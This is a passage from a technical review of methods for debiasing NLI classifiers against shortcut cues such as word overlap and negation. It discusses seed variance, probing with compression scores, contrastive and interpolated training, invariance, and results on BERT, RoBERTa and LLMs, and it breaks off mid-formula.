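Two classifiers that differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training examples can score very differently on a challenge set. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT on MNLI 100 times. Accuracy on ordinary MNLI data stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%, but accuracy on the HANS examples where overlap wrongly suggests entailment ranged from 5% to 55%, so a single run on such a test is weak evidence of how well a method works.

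Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, a team that included Bansal, traced this instability to test examples that resemble each other. Let Cᵢ be 1 if the model gets example i right and 0 otherwise. Over repeated training runs, the variance of accuracy on N examples is

Var(Acc) = (1/N²) Σᵢ Var(Cᵢ) + (2/N²) Σᵢ<ⱼ Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ)

The first sum shrinks as the test set grows. The second stays large if many examples come from one template, because the model tends to get them all right or all wrong. For BERT on HANS, the standard deviation over ten runs was 1.51 points, and it would have been 0.10 if the examples had been independent. On the hard part of SNLI, which consists of natural sentences, it was 0.40 and would have been 0.30.

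The balanced sets also consist of natural sentences, so they should be more stable than the stress tests, and they are. From the standard deviations s₁ and s₂ that Zhou and Bansal give for five runs with and without the constraint, the standard error of each difference is √((s₁² + s₂²)/5). These are the results for the three-layer classifier, in percentage points:

| Test | Change with the prediction-layer method | Standard error |
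|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MNLI data | −1.4 | 0.2 |
| Contradiction words, balanced, hard half | +10.6 | 1.3 |
| Contradiction words, balanced, all | +2.1 | 0.5 |
| Contradiction words, Stress*, hard half | +9.3 | 1.9 |
| Word overlap, balanced, hard half | +9.9 | 0.8 |
| Word overlap, balanced, all | −1.2 | 0.5 |
| Word overlap, stress test, hard half | +9.0 | 4.8 |

The gains on the balanced hard halves are far larger than random seeds could produce. The lead over classifiers trained on repeated examples, 7.3 points for contradiction words and 4.6 for overlap, is also far larger than that, provided that those classifiers vary about as much as ordinary ones. The gain on the overlap stress test is less than twice its standard error, although the two-layer classifier gained about as much.

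Besides random seeds, the choice of test pairs is also a source of error, and more training runs do not reduce it. For an accuracy near 50% on a half of 550 pairs, the standard error from this source is about two points. For accuracy on all 1,100 pairs, it is about 1.3 points. Part of this error cancels when the two classifiers are compared, because both are tested on the same pairs. Still, the small changes in overall accuracy might not hold for a new sample of sentences, while the gains on the hard half very probably would.

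Debiasing may add to the variance between runs. Clark and colleagues saw high variance on HANS and suspected that combining two models made it worse. In 2026, Ravuru and Srivastava reported that a variant of product of experts improved BERT's performance on HANS by 12.6 points, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points over three seeds. Zhou and Bansal's constraint cut the standard deviation of hard-half accuracy from 9.6 to 4.6 points on the overlap stress test but raised it from 0.8 to 1.5 on the balanced overlap set.

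### A change of level and a change of technique

Zhou and Bansal attribute the weak results of their embedding method to the level at which it debiases, but the two methods they compared also differ in other ways. The embedding method uses gradient reversal against a network that, in its best variant, takes a single word as input, while the prediction-layer method uses orthogonal projection against a sub-model that takes all the words of both sentences.

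Zhou and Bansal's preliminary experiments suggest that technique matters, because gradient reversal worked less well than projection even when both used the bag-of-words sub-model. The sub-model's wider coverage of the sentences therefore can't explain all of the projection's advantage. They give no figures for this test and didn't try projection on the word embeddings, so we don't know how much of the advantage comes from the technique and how much from the level at which it is applied.

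Gradient reversal might also have done better in a stronger form. *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training* applied it to the sentence vectors of a similar model, with GloVe embeddings and a recurrent encoder. Without an adversary, new classifiers predicted the label from the hypothesis vector alone with 66% accuracy. One adversary reduced this only to 62%, but twenty reduced it to 53%. The bias was easier to remove from smaller vectors. With 256 dimensions instead of 2,048, one adversary reduced accuracy to 44%.

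The twenty adversaries also improved average accuracy over 13 NLI datasets by 2.5 points, compared with 1.6 for one adversary and 1.2 for product of experts. Because these experiments targeted hypothesis-only cues, they don't show whether more adversaries would help with overlap. However, they show that one weak result with a single adversary is a poor reason to reject the technique or the level at which it was applied.

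The levels also overlap. When Zhou and Bansal added the projection, they froze only the bottom layer of the trained classifier, so the upper layers of the sentence encoder could change along with the prediction layer. Freezing the whole encoder, as deep feature reweighting does, would have shown how much the prediction layer can achieve alone.

### Starting points, tuning and the choice of classifier

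The 4.2-point gain on contradiction words is the least certain of the main findings because the embedding runs all started from one trained classifier and have no reported standard deviations.

The prediction-layer runs also started from an already trained classifier, so the extra training itself may have helped. Zhou and Bansal do not report results for an ordinary classifier given the same additional training. Extra training alone made little difference for BERT. When Rajaee and colleagues trained it on MNLI for 20 epochs instead of three, its accuracy on the hard half of HANS rose from 29.3% to 32.6%, with standard deviations above four points.

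Tuning is a more serious problem for Zhou and Bansal's claim that both model-level methods can be used without knowing the bias in advance. They tuned all hyperparameters on stress tests that target the two biases under study. Someone facing an unknown bias would have no such data and might choose settings that work less well. The balanced sets measure the same two biases, so they can't show how well the methods would work on a bias that wasn't used for tuning.

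Finally, Zhou and Bansal tested only the data methods on BERT. They preferred classifiers that encode the two sentences separately because these are easier to control, and because the sentences interact only in the top classifier, which makes it easier to compare the effects of different constraints. Their other reason was that BERT has no single vector to constrain, but this applies only to the projection, not to the embedding method.

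The choice of classifier had a larger effect than any of the interventions. Without debiasing, BERT scored 71.2% on the hard half for contradiction words and 87.0% for overlap, while the constrained BiLSTM scored well below that, at 56.3% and 69.3%. BERT's calculated scores on the easy half are 97.2% and 94.0%, so the gap between the halves was 26 points for contradiction words but only 7 for overlap. On natural sentences, a prediction-layer method for BERT would therefore have had much more contradiction-word bias than overlap bias left to remove.

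## Whether the shortcut is removed or merely unused

A debiased classifier can do better on the hard half because its pair representation no longer contains the shortcut, or because the prediction layer gives the shortcut less weight. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these cases. Zhou and Bansal measured only predictions, and their projection erases nothing from the pair representation, so it may still have contained both shortcuts after debiasing.

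### Reading a feature from the pair representation

To find out whether debiasing removed the shortcut or left it unused, researchers freeze the trained model, save its pair representations and train a small classifier, called a probe, on them. The probe predicts a property of the pair, such as whether the hypothesis contains a negation word.

A probe's accuracy is a poor measure of how clearly a representation encodes a property, because a flexible probe can memorise labels. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, compared real part-of-speech tags with tags drawn at random for each word. On the lowest layer of ELMo, an early language model, their probe reached 93.7% accuracy on the real tags and 96.3% on the random ones.

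They therefore measure how much data the probe needs as well as how well it ends up doing. Imagine a sender who knows the labels and a receiver who has only the representations. The sender transmits the labels in blocks, and after each block both sides train the same probe on everything sent so far. The better the probe predicts the next block, the fewer bits that block takes. The total is

L_online = t₁ · log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1)

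where K is the number of possible labels, t₁ is the size of the first block, and pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the correct labels in the next one. Without a probe, n labels take n · log₂ K bits. The compression score is this number divided by L_online, so a higher score means that the feature is easier to extract. For ELMo's lowest layer, the score was 29.5 for the real tags and 16.9 for the random ones, which reverses the ranking by accuracy.

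Suppose we have 1,000 sentence pairs, half of them with full word overlap. Sending the overlap labels without a probe takes 1,000 bits. The sender transmits the first 100 labels this way, and the sender and receiver both train the probe after 100 labels and again after 400.

- With one representation, the probe gives each correct label a probability of 0.8 after 100 examples and 0.95 after 400. The next 300 labels take 97 bits and the last 600 take 44. The total is 241 bits, for a compression score of 4.1.
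- With another, the probability is only 0.6 after 100 examples but again 0.95 after 400. The middle block now takes 221 bits, the total is 365, and the score is 2.7.

Both probes end up equally good, but the first representation makes overlap easier to find.

### Better predictions, more readable shortcuts

*Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) applied this measure to BERT models trained with and without a bias-only model. It used linear probes to detect three properties of the hypothesis: whether it contains one of 27 negation words, whether all its words occur in the premise, and whether it is a subsequence of the premise. Half of the pairs in each probing dataset had the property being probed.

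The table shows some of their MNLI results, averaged over five runs. The last column gives the percent accuracy on the HANS examples where overlap wrongly suggests entailment.

| BERT model | Bias-only model | Overlap compression | HANS, overlap non-entailments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | – | 1.4 | – |
| Pretrained only | – | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary training | – | 3.2 | 38.9 |
| Product of experts | Overlap features | 4.0 | 65.3 |
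| Debiased focal loss | Overlap features | 4.0 | 67.4 |
| Confidence regularisation | Briefly trained BERT | 4.6 | 53.2 |
| Product of experts | TinyBERT | 3.6 | 63.5 |
| Debiased focal loss | TinyBERT | 4.8 | 75.3 |

Ordinary training on MNLI makes lexical overlap easier to detect in BERT's representations than it was after pretraining, and debiasing makes it easier still. All eight debiased models had higher compression scores and did better on HANS than the ordinarily trained model. The same was true of the subsequence cue.

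Mendelson and Belinkov also probed for nine general linguistic properties, to check whether debiasing makes every feature of a sentence easier to extract. The scores for these properties changed much less. Verb tense, for instance, scored 2.4 with ordinary training and an average of 2.5 across the debiased models.

They also report how strongly a model's compression score correlates with its improvement on the relevant challenge set:

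| Cue | SNLI | MNLI | FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation words | 0.76 | −0.26 | 0.29 |
| Overlap | 0.75 | 0.36 | – |
| Subsequence | 0.67 | 0.63 | – |

Six of the seven correlations are positive, but each rests on only six to eight models, and none would be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test. The claim that better debiasing goes with a more readable shortcut is therefore less certain than the claim that debiased models have more readable shortcuts than ordinary ones. Varying the strength of one method gives better evidence for a link. When Mendelson and Belinkov raised the exponent γ of debiased focal loss from 1 to 4, both the overlap and subsequence cues became easier to extract.

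There were exceptions. On SNLI, confidence regularisation made the overlap shortcut harder to read, lowering its compression score from 4.6 to 4.2, but accuracy on the HANS examples rose from 48.4% to 62.0%. One of the focal-loss models showed a similar pattern. On MNLI, every debiased model had a higher compression score for negation than the ordinary one, so that shortcut was easier to read, but accuracy on the hard MNLI examples stayed within about a point of its original 76.7%.

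### Readable features that the model doesn't use

A probe's success in recovering a feature doesn't prove that the model relies on it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained BiLSTM classifiers similar to Zhou and Bansal's only on MNLI pairs in which both main verbs are in the past tense, so tense could not help predict the label. A probe still recovered the tense of new sentences with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% when the classifier had trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. Much of this information came from the pretrained word embeddings. In models trained on all of MNLI, starting from random embeddings instead of pretrained ones reduced the probe's accuracy from 82.5% to 61.4%, where chance is 50%.

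A classifier can also use a shortcut that an adversary fails to detect. Kumar and colleagues describe a case in which a model compresses evidence about a person's profession and gender into a single number. An adversary trained to predict gender from this number does no better than chance, whether the number reflects profession alone or a certain mixture of the two. Both versions predict profession perfectly, but the mixture separates the professions by a wider margin. Training therefore selects the mixture, and the final classifier uses gender.

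A probe may also respond to something other than its intended target. A synthetic test in *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) made the directions of a target feature and an irrelevant one increasingly similar. The target remained almost as easy to decode, but the probe became far more sensitive to changes in the irrelevant feature. In MNLI, a probe for overlap could be detecting entailment instead, since most pairs with full overlap are entailments. Mendelson and Belinkov repeated their analysis within each label and found the same trends, so the label can't fully explain their results.

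### Contrastive training

Lyu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding*, treat the readable shortcut as a defect. In their view, reweighting lowers in-distribution accuracy because it changes only how the model maps the shortcut to a label. Their method, debiasing contrastive learning (DCT), changes the pair representations directly. It moves pairs with the same label but different cues closer together, and pairs with similar cues but different labels further apart.

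1. A TinyBERT trained on the whole training set serves as the bias-only model.
2. The examples that it gets wrong with a confidence of at least 0.6 form a debiasing set. In these examples, a cue probably points to the wrong label.
3. For each training pair, called the anchor, DCT takes positives from the debiasing set. They have the same label as the anchor, and DCT selects the 150 whose representations are furthest from it.
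4. DCT also selects a negative, which has a different label but is the anchor's nearest neighbour in the bias-only model's representation. The choice changes each epoch because it uses the version of the bias-only model saved at that epoch. A queue of recent examples supplies further negatives.

If the anchor is an entailment with high overlap, a positive might be an entailment whose hypothesis uses quite different words. A negative might pair "The doctors visited the lawyer" with "The lawyer visited the doctors". A representation that grouped pairs by overlap would put the anchor close to the negative and far from the positive.

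For an anchor with representation zᵢ, the contrastive loss is

L_DCT = −(1/|P|) Σⱼ log [ exp(zᵢ · zⱼ / τ) / Σₖ exp(zᵢ · zₖ / τ) ]

where j runs over the set of positives P and k over the negatives. The temperature τ is 0.04, so a negative whose dot product with the anchor is 0.1 higher than another's counts about 12 times as much. The most similar negatives therefore dominate the sum. The contrastive loss makes up a tenth of the total loss, and the ordinary classification loss makes up the rest.

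Lyu and colleagues used the same TinyBERT to train three reweighting methods for comparison. These are their results for BERT on MNLI, with accuracies in percent:

| Method | Overlap compression | Negation compression | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.29 | 2.44 | 84.2 | 61.2 |
| Example reweighting | 3.68 | 2.53 | 82.6 | 66.2 |
| Product of experts | 3.68 | 2.47 | 81.6 | 67.3 |
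| Confidence regularisation | 4.34 | 2.70 | 84.2 | 64.9 |
| DCT | 2.79 | 1.88 | 84.2 | 68.3 |

The first four rows match Mendelson and Belinkov's finding for overlap, though the increases for negation are small. DCT lowered both compression scores by several times their standard deviation and had the highest HANS accuracy, with no drop in MNLI accuracy. On FEVER, it lowered negation compression from 2.57 to 2.21 and raised accuracy on FEVER-Symmetric from 56.5% to 63.3%.

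The choice of positives and negatives accounts for most of the gain. Contrastive training with randomly chosen examples reached 63.2% on HANS, two points above ordinary training, and selecting the examples added another five points.

DCT makes the shortcuts harder to detect but is far from erasing them. The probe still detected overlap with 85.4% accuracy, down from 88.8%, and negation with 80.3%, down from 85.4%. The overlap compression of 2.79 is also well above the 1.9 that Mendelson and Belinkov measured for BERT before any training on NLI.

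### Interpolated learning

Interpolated learning (Korakakis et al., July 2025) also changes the pair representations during training. It blends examples that TinyBERT misclassifies into examples with the same label that TinyBERT classifies correctly. Blending the correctly classified examples into the misclassified ones instead lowered accuracy on HANS.

Their comparison includes deep feature reweighting (DFR) and Group DRO. Compression scores come with standard deviations over five runs, and accuracies are in percent.

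| Method | Overlap compression | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.9 ± 0.3 | 84.9 | 62.4 |
| Product of experts | 3.9 ± 0.2 | 83.8 | 69.7 |
| Confidence regularisation | 4.5 ± 0.3 | 84.7 | 71.9 |
| Group DRO | 3.1 ± 0.2 | 84.3 | 72.5 |
| DFR | 3.0 ± 0.4 | 84.4 | 72.3 |
| Interpolated learning | 2.7 ± 0.3 | 84.6 | 75.6 |

Korakakis and colleagues conclude that their method reduces shortcut features in the representation, but the evidence is weak because the drop from 2.9 to 2.7 is smaller than either standard deviation. Negation compression fell by the same amount, from 2.7 to 2.5, and the score for subsequences didn't change. A safer conclusion is that interpolated learning gained 13 points on HANS without making the shortcuts more readable.

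DFR is a useful check because it reuses the encoder from ordinary training and so should leave extractability unchanged. Extractability did stay the same, yet HANS accuracy rose by ten points. This also suggests that refitting the last layer can help with overlap as well as negation. Ravuru and Srivastava found a smaller gain, from 52.4% to 56.8%, with a version of DFR for BERT.

About half of the gain from interpolated learning comes from blending examples in general. Mixup, an older technique that blends random pairs of examples, reached 69.3% on HANS in the same experiments. The choice of bias-only model mattered little, as HANS accuracy stayed between 74.8% and 75.6% with several alternatives, including one that used the main model's own early mistakes to identify the hard examples. TinyBERT's errors included 95.1% of the MNLI examples known to go against a shortcut, but this figure doesn't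 measure how many of its other errors were difficult or mislabelled pairs.

Korakakis and colleagues tested mislabelling directly by adding 5% label noise to the training data. Interpolated learning then scored 64.8% on MNLI, and ordinary training scored 41.8%, which was 43 points lower than without the noise. Noise at this level would not normally cause such a large drop, so this comparison needs replication.

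### Features that a good classifier needs

DCT and interpolated learning both performed well without making lexical overlap easier to extract, and the best focal-loss model performed well even though overlap became much easier to extract. A model can therefore make better predictions without overlap becoming harder to extract. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) goes further, arguing that removal is the wrong goal for cues such as negation and overlap, which are necessary but not sufficient for determining the label.

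To estimate necessity, the researchers had a language model replace the feature in a sample of 20 examples and judged whether the label had changed. The estimate was 0.8 for negation words, 0.7 for overlap and 0 for two exclamation marks at the end of the hypothesis. The sample is too small to rank negation and overlap, but both clearly differ from the exclamation marks.

One of the paper's examples has the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" and the hypothesis "The differential will not grow". Three more hypotheses complete the pattern:

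| Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|
| The differential will grow | Entailment |
| The differential will not grow | Contradiction |
| The differential will shrink | Contradiction |
| The differential will not shrink | Entailment |

Here "not", "grow" and "shrink" each occur once with each label, so no single word predicts the label, which is Gardner and colleagues' condition for an unbiased dataset. Yet adding or deleting "not" changes the label every time. A classifier whose representation has lost "not" must give the same answer to "will grow" and "will not grow", so it can get at most two of the four right.

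The example also suggests why a probe can still detect a cue after debiasing. To classify these pairs, a model has to combine "not" with the verb, and a probe can recover "not" from the combination. The researchers tested this idea with artificial sequences of symbols. In one task, the label depended only on whether the first two symbols matched. In the other, the label was reversed if the sequence contained the symbol "2". As the correlation between "2" and the label weakened, "2" became harder to recover in the first task, where it was irrelevant, but not in the second, where the model needed it.

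RoBERTa-large behaved similarly when trained on MNLI, with the exclamation marks added artificially as a cue for "neutral". The table gives compression scores.

| Training | Overlap | Negation | Exclamation marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.5 | 2.6 | 47.6 |
| Balanced subset | 3.6 | 2.6 | 10.2 |
| Group DRO | 4.7 | 2.8 | 14.7 |
| Product of experts | 4.2 | 2.8 | 42.9 |
| Debiased focal loss | 3.9 | 2.9 | 48.5 |

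Balancing the data made the irrelevant cue much harder to extract and left the necessary cues as easy to extract as before. Focal loss fits this pattern less well, because the exclamation marks became no harder to extract.

If overlap is necessary for recognizing entailment, erasing it should lower accuracy on entailments. Ravuru and Srivastava's results for BERT are consistent with this. Linear erasure with LEACE raised accuracy on the HANS overlap non-entailments from 10% to 50%, but accuracy on entailments, calculated from the overall figures, fell from about 99% to 75%. Product of experts reached 54% on the same non-entailments and kept about 95% on entailments. The non-entailment scores varied by 10 to 19 points between runs, so the difference between 50% and 54% means little, but the drop in entailment accuracy after erasure is large.

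The same distinction affects how to interpret HANS scores. A test for a necessary feature has to hold that feature fixed and change something else, and the model may fail because of the change. RoBERTa-large was right on only 56.2% of HANS non-entailments, but on 93.6% of ordinary MNLI non-entailments in which over 80% of the hypothesis's words occur in the premise. BERT was right on 12.9% and 82.5%, respectively. HANS contains constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as "Probably the artists saw the authors", so part of a low score reflects unfamiliar grammar rather than reliance on overlap.

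### The case for invariance

The opposing view starts from a simple test: if a change to the input shouldn't matter, the prediction shouldn't change. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define a predictor f as counterfactually invariant to an attribute Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

where X(z) is the text as it would have been if Z had had the value z. Their main argument for invariance concerns new domains. The association between negation and contradiction comes from the habits of crowdworkers, and other writers may have other habits. Under certain assumptions about how the data arose, Veitch and colleagues prove that the invariant predictor with the lowest loss on the training data is also the best invariant predictor in any domain where only this association has changed.

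MNLI crowdworkers received a label and wrote a hypothesis to fit it. Nobody can observe what a crowdworker would have written otherwise, so Veitch and colleagues derive a condition that ordinary data can test. For data of this kind, a predictor that is invariant to a feature must give outputs that are independent of that feature among examples with the same label. They add a penalty to the loss when, within a label, the distribution of predictions differs between hypotheses with and without a negation word. With BERT on MNLI, the penalty considerably improved worst-group accuracy and lowered overall accuracy only slightly. When it was too strong, the model gave every pair the same answer. A penalty that ignored the label, and so required the same distribution of predictions with and without negation overall, brought no improvement.

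Contradictions are much more common among MNLI hypotheses with a negation word than among those without one. A perfect classifier would reproduce that difference, so it would be penalized by any penalty that ignores the label.

A classifier can be invariant in this sense and still use the word "not". Veitch and colleagues treat the word as a sign of something earlier, the writer's decision to use negation. A writer who needed a contradiction and decided against negation could have written "The differential will shrink" instead of "The differential will not grow". An invariant classifier has to label both as contradictions, which it can do only by using "not". A classifier that ignores the word and relies on "grow" and "shrink" alone gets "will shrink" right and "will not grow" wrong. Its predictions then vary with negation among pairs that share a label, so it fails the test.

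Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that an invariant predictor discards any part of the text that is both influenced by the attribute and relevant to the label, even if that part would be useful in every domain. Invariance is guaranteed to give the best worst-case performance only when the association between attribute and label is purely spurious, which is plausible for exclamation marks but not for lexical overlap.

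*Informativeness and Invariance* shows that removing a word's correlation with the label and making the label invariant to that word are separate goals. If reviewers happen to like pizza, "pizza" predicts a positive review, although replacing it with "sushi" wouldn't change the sentiment. In the four hypotheses about the differential, "not" doesn't predict the label, but removing it changes the label. The paper also points out that neither criterion treats negation differently from content words. By either criterion, an argument for erasing "not" would apply equally to "grow", so erasing only the negation would need a further reason.

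A shortcut that can still be detected in an encoder's representations can regain its influence if someone later trains a new prediction layer on them with biased data. DCT lowers this risk, but a linear probe can still detect overlap with 85% accuracy, so a new linear layer could learn to use it too.

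## Whether the ranking holds for pretrained and large language models

Zhou and Bansal ranked the interventions on a BiLSTM whose sentence encoder had no pretraining. BERT and RoBERTa learn a great deal about sentences before NLI training, which could change the order of the interventions or make them less useful. The broadest test so far is *UNMASK* (August 2026), in which Ravuru and Srivastava compared interventions on the training data, the loss, the pair representation and the last layer. They tested neither word-embedding debiasing nor HEX, so their results can't directly confirm or overturn the 2020 ranking.

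### Which cues a model uses

Ravuru and Srivastava first looked for cues automatically, in four steps:

1. GPT-4o reads small batches from 5,000 MNLI pairs, without the labels, and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of Python that is true or false for any pair, such as "the sentences share more than two words". This gave 625 candidates.
2. After removing duplicates and faulty code, a program measures how strongly each pattern goes with a label and repeats the test on held-out pairs. The ten best cues remain.
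3. A screening test takes pairs that have the cue but a different label from the one it suggests. The trained model has to predict the suggested label more often on these pairs than on pairs without the cue.
4. GPT-4o edits pairs to remove the cue while keeping the relation between the sentences, and a second language model checks the label. If the trained model's probability for the suggested label falls significantly, and by more than three points on average, the cue counts as one the model uses.

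BERT passed the last test on nine cues and RoBERTa on six. Removing overlap cues lowered the probability BERT assigned to entailment by 11 to 15 points, and removing negation words from the hypothesis lowered the probability it assigned to contradiction by 8 points.

These figures are upper limits on the effect of any single cue, because an edit usually removes several at once. Some edits also change the true relation between the sentences. A human reviewer checked 50 edited NLI pairs and found five where the original label had become doubtful. A perfect classifier might change its answer on those pairs too, so faulty edits could explain part of the drop.

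Other edits keep the cue but reword it. In one example, GPT-4o replaced "neither" and "no one" with "cannot" and "unknown". The program counted the negation as removed because "cannot" wasn't on its word list.

The counts of nine and six are also uncertain, because some cues were tested on few sentence pairs. The cue that neither model was found to use combines a word such as "always" in the premise with one such as "never" in the hypothesis. Its odds ratio for contradiction is 10, the highest of all ten, but the test had only 27 pairs and about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of the size observed in BERT. The three cues that only BERT was found to use had between 47 and 78 pairs each. RoBERTa did use all of the common cues, and not relying on those would have been more impressive.

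### Product of experts leads on BERT

For product of experts, the bias-only model's only input was whether each of these cues was present. A group-weighted version also gave more weight to rare combinations of cue and label. Another debiasing method fine-tuned the whole model on groups of equal size, and LEACE erased the cues from the model's vectors.

The table gives accuracy in percent and, for HANS, the standard deviation over three runs. All the models were trained on MNLI, so SNLI tests them on ordinary examples from another dataset.

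| Method | BERT, HANS | BERT, SNLI | RoBERTa, HANS | RoBERTa, SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 52.4 ± 1.7 | 80.1 | 74.5 ± 1.4 | 84.3 |
| Product of experts | 63.8 ± 4.1 | 80.2 | 78.0 ± 1.1 | 84.7 |
| Product of experts, group-weighted | 65.0 ± 4.4 | 80.0 | 78.6 ± 0.6 | 84.4 |
| SCER | 59.6 ± 2.9 | 80.3 | 75.3 ± 1.2 | 84.7 |
| Just Train Twice | 58.2 ± 2.1 | 75.4 | 72.5 ± 0.3 | 81.9 |
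| LEACE | 57.3 ± 4.2 | 62.6 | 71.6 ± 5.4 | 82.3 |
| Full fine-tuning on balanced groups | 56.8 ± 3.5 | 79.6 | 76.7 ± 0.7 | 84.2 |

On BERT, both forms of product of experts kept accuracy on matched MNLI within 1.2 points of ordinary training, while LEACE lost about 15 points. Product of experts has an advantage of 11.4 points over ordinary training, which is more than four times the standard error. Its advantage over SCER is 4.3 points, about one and a half times the standard error, so three runs are too few to tell which of the two is better.

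The comparison also put SCER at a disadvantage on HANS, a test built around overlap, because Ravuru and Srivastava gave it only the negation cue, while the other methods that use named cues also had the overlap cues. SCER still gained seven points there. It did slightly better than the other methods on worst-group accuracy, where negation defines the groups. BERT reached 73.9% with SCER, 73.2% with group-weighted product of experts and 62.1% with ordinary training. The worst group has only 87 examples, so SCER's lead over group-weighted product of experts is less than one example.

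The next table breaks down accuracy on the HANS examples where the answer is non-entailment, again in percent and over three runs.

| Model and method | Overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary training | 9.5 ± 9.8 | 1.4 ± 1.2 | 5.3 ± 0.9 |
| BERT, group-weighted product of experts | 55.5 ± 18.5 | 19.3 ± 5.3 | 34.7 ± 0.9 |
| BERT, SCER | 36.0 ± 17.4 | 6.7 ± 2.3 | 21.2 ± 4.8 |
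| BERT, LEACE | 50.2 ± 12.5 | 35.8 ± 25.5 | 34.3 ± 12.7 |
| RoBERTa, ordinary training | 80.5 ± 5.5 | 30.2 ± 6.7 | 40.7 ± 4.4 |
| RoBERTa, group-weighted product of experts | 90.2 ± 3.4 | 39.8 ± 6.8 | 55.2 ± 3.8 |
| RoBERTa, SCER | 81.8 ± 3.4 | 27.8 ± 4.4 | 46.0 ± 5.6 |
| RoBERTa, LEACE | 94.9 ± 2.9 | 59.3 ± 10.2 | 63.1 ± 5.6 |

BERT's scores in the overlap column are very unstable. With plain product of experts, the three runs scored 51%, 75% and 37%. The constituent scores are much steadier and show a similar pattern, with the group-weighted version gaining 29 points.

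LEACE has the best scores in several columns, but these come with the drop in accuracy on entailments already noted.

BERT's d′, the rough check also applied to the 2020 results, rises from about 0.9 to 1.2 with product of experts and with SCER, but falls to 0.6 with Just Train Twice and 0.4 with LEACE. Product of experts therefore seems to have made BERT better at telling the classes apart, while Just Train Twice and LEACE mainly made it predict entailment less often. Only the large differences are worth considering, because d′ is based on normal distributions, which fit a template-based test such as HANS poorly.

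### A setback for refitting the last layer

Refitting only the last layer of BERT lowered matched MNLI accuracy by 3.4 points without a compensating gain on HANS. The 56.8% in the first table comes from the variant that fine-tunes the whole model, so it isn't evidence that refitting the last layer is enough. Worst-group accuracy fell from 62.1% to 37.9%, whereas Kirichenko and colleagues raised it by almost nine points with the same kind of model.

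Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that a last layer on a frozen encoder can't correct patterns spread over three labels. That can't be true in general, because deep feature reweighting, which retrains only the last layer, worked for Kirichenko and colleagues with three labels and gained Korakakis and colleagues ten points on HANS. The data may matter more than the number of labels. Kirichenko and colleagues balanced held-out pairs for one cue, while Ravuru and Srivastava balanced groups for nine cues at once, using training pairs that the encoder had already learned to fit.

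The original recipe, with its penalty on the absolute weights, was also unstable when they ran it. With BERT, it gave matched MNLI accuracies of 51.5%, 72.1% and 79.7% in three runs. They used a milder penalty for their main results. With RoBERTa, the original recipe gave almost the same MNLI accuracy in every run, but its HANS score of 75.1% was barely above that of ordinary training.

The refitted layer looks better on the edited examples. When an edit removed a cue, BERT's predictions shifted 62% less after refitting and 52% less with product of experts. But a model that has become less confident overall will also shift less, so this result is weaker evidence than a gain on HANS would have been.

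The order reverses on toxicity detection, where refitting BERT's last layer gave the highest worst-group accuracy, 71.8%, compared with 66.0% for product of experts and 59.0% for ordinary training.

### The effect of stronger pretraining

RoBERTa with ordinary training scores 74.5% on HANS, 9.5 points more than the best debiased BERT. The two models have much the same architecture, but RoBERTa was pretrained for longer and on more text. Changing the pretrained model therefore reduced overlap bias more than any of the interventions did, much as switching from a BiLSTM to BERT did in 2020.

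Debiasing also has less effect on RoBERTa. Group-weighted product of experts gains 4.1 points instead of 12.6, and SCER's gain of 0.8 is smaller than its standard error. Debiasing changes d′ little, from about 2.2 with ordinary training to between 2.0 and 2.3 with SCER, balanced fine-tuning and both forms of product of experts. The gains on RoBERTa therefore seem to come more from a lower tendency to answer "entailment" than from a better ability to tell entailment from non-entailment.

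There is still a lot of bias to remove. RoBERTa correctly classifies 80.5% of the overlap non-entailments, but only 30.2% of the subsequence ones and 40.7% of the constituent ones. It still often predicts that "The senator near the lawyer danced" entails "The lawyer danced".

Better pretraining doesn't help with every kind of shortcut. With ordinary training, RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy in toxicity detection was 3.3 points lower than BERT's. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that stronger pretraining helps with word overlap but doesn't stop models from associating toxicity with mentions of groups such as Muslims or gay people.

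### Large language models as pair classifiers

Researchers can prompt a large language model to classify sentence pairs, with or without a few examples, or fine-tune it on NLI data as they would BERT.

Fine-tuning can teach the overlap shortcut even to a model with billions of parameters. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) put a classification layer on Llama 2 7B, trained it on MNLI, and then trained it further on pairs written by another copy of Llama 2. In one version of this data, the hypothesis was made entirely of premise words in all the entailment pairs and only in those. After training on that version, the model's accuracy on the HANS overlap non-entailments dropped towards zero.

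Training on an unfiltered sample of the generated pairs did not consistently lower HANS accuracy, although further training on real MNLI pairs usually gave better results. This is probably because the generated data were hardly more biased than MNLI. According to the paper's counts, 90% of MNLI pairs whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise are entailments, compared with 92% in the generated data.

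Three more recent experiments measured HANS accuracy before and after an attempt at debiasing.

*Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (Sun, Kan and colleagues, 2025) uses prompts with three examples from MNLI. It tests four debiasing methods designed for prompted models, none of which involves further training.

Sun, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-Guided Causal Intervention for Autonomous Debiasing Large Language Models*, changed the training data. An automatic search lists features that a fine-tuned model seems to rely on, and Llama 3.1 8B then rewrites training examples until every feature is uninformative about the answer. Their condition is

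N(yᵢ, b) = N(yⱼ, b)

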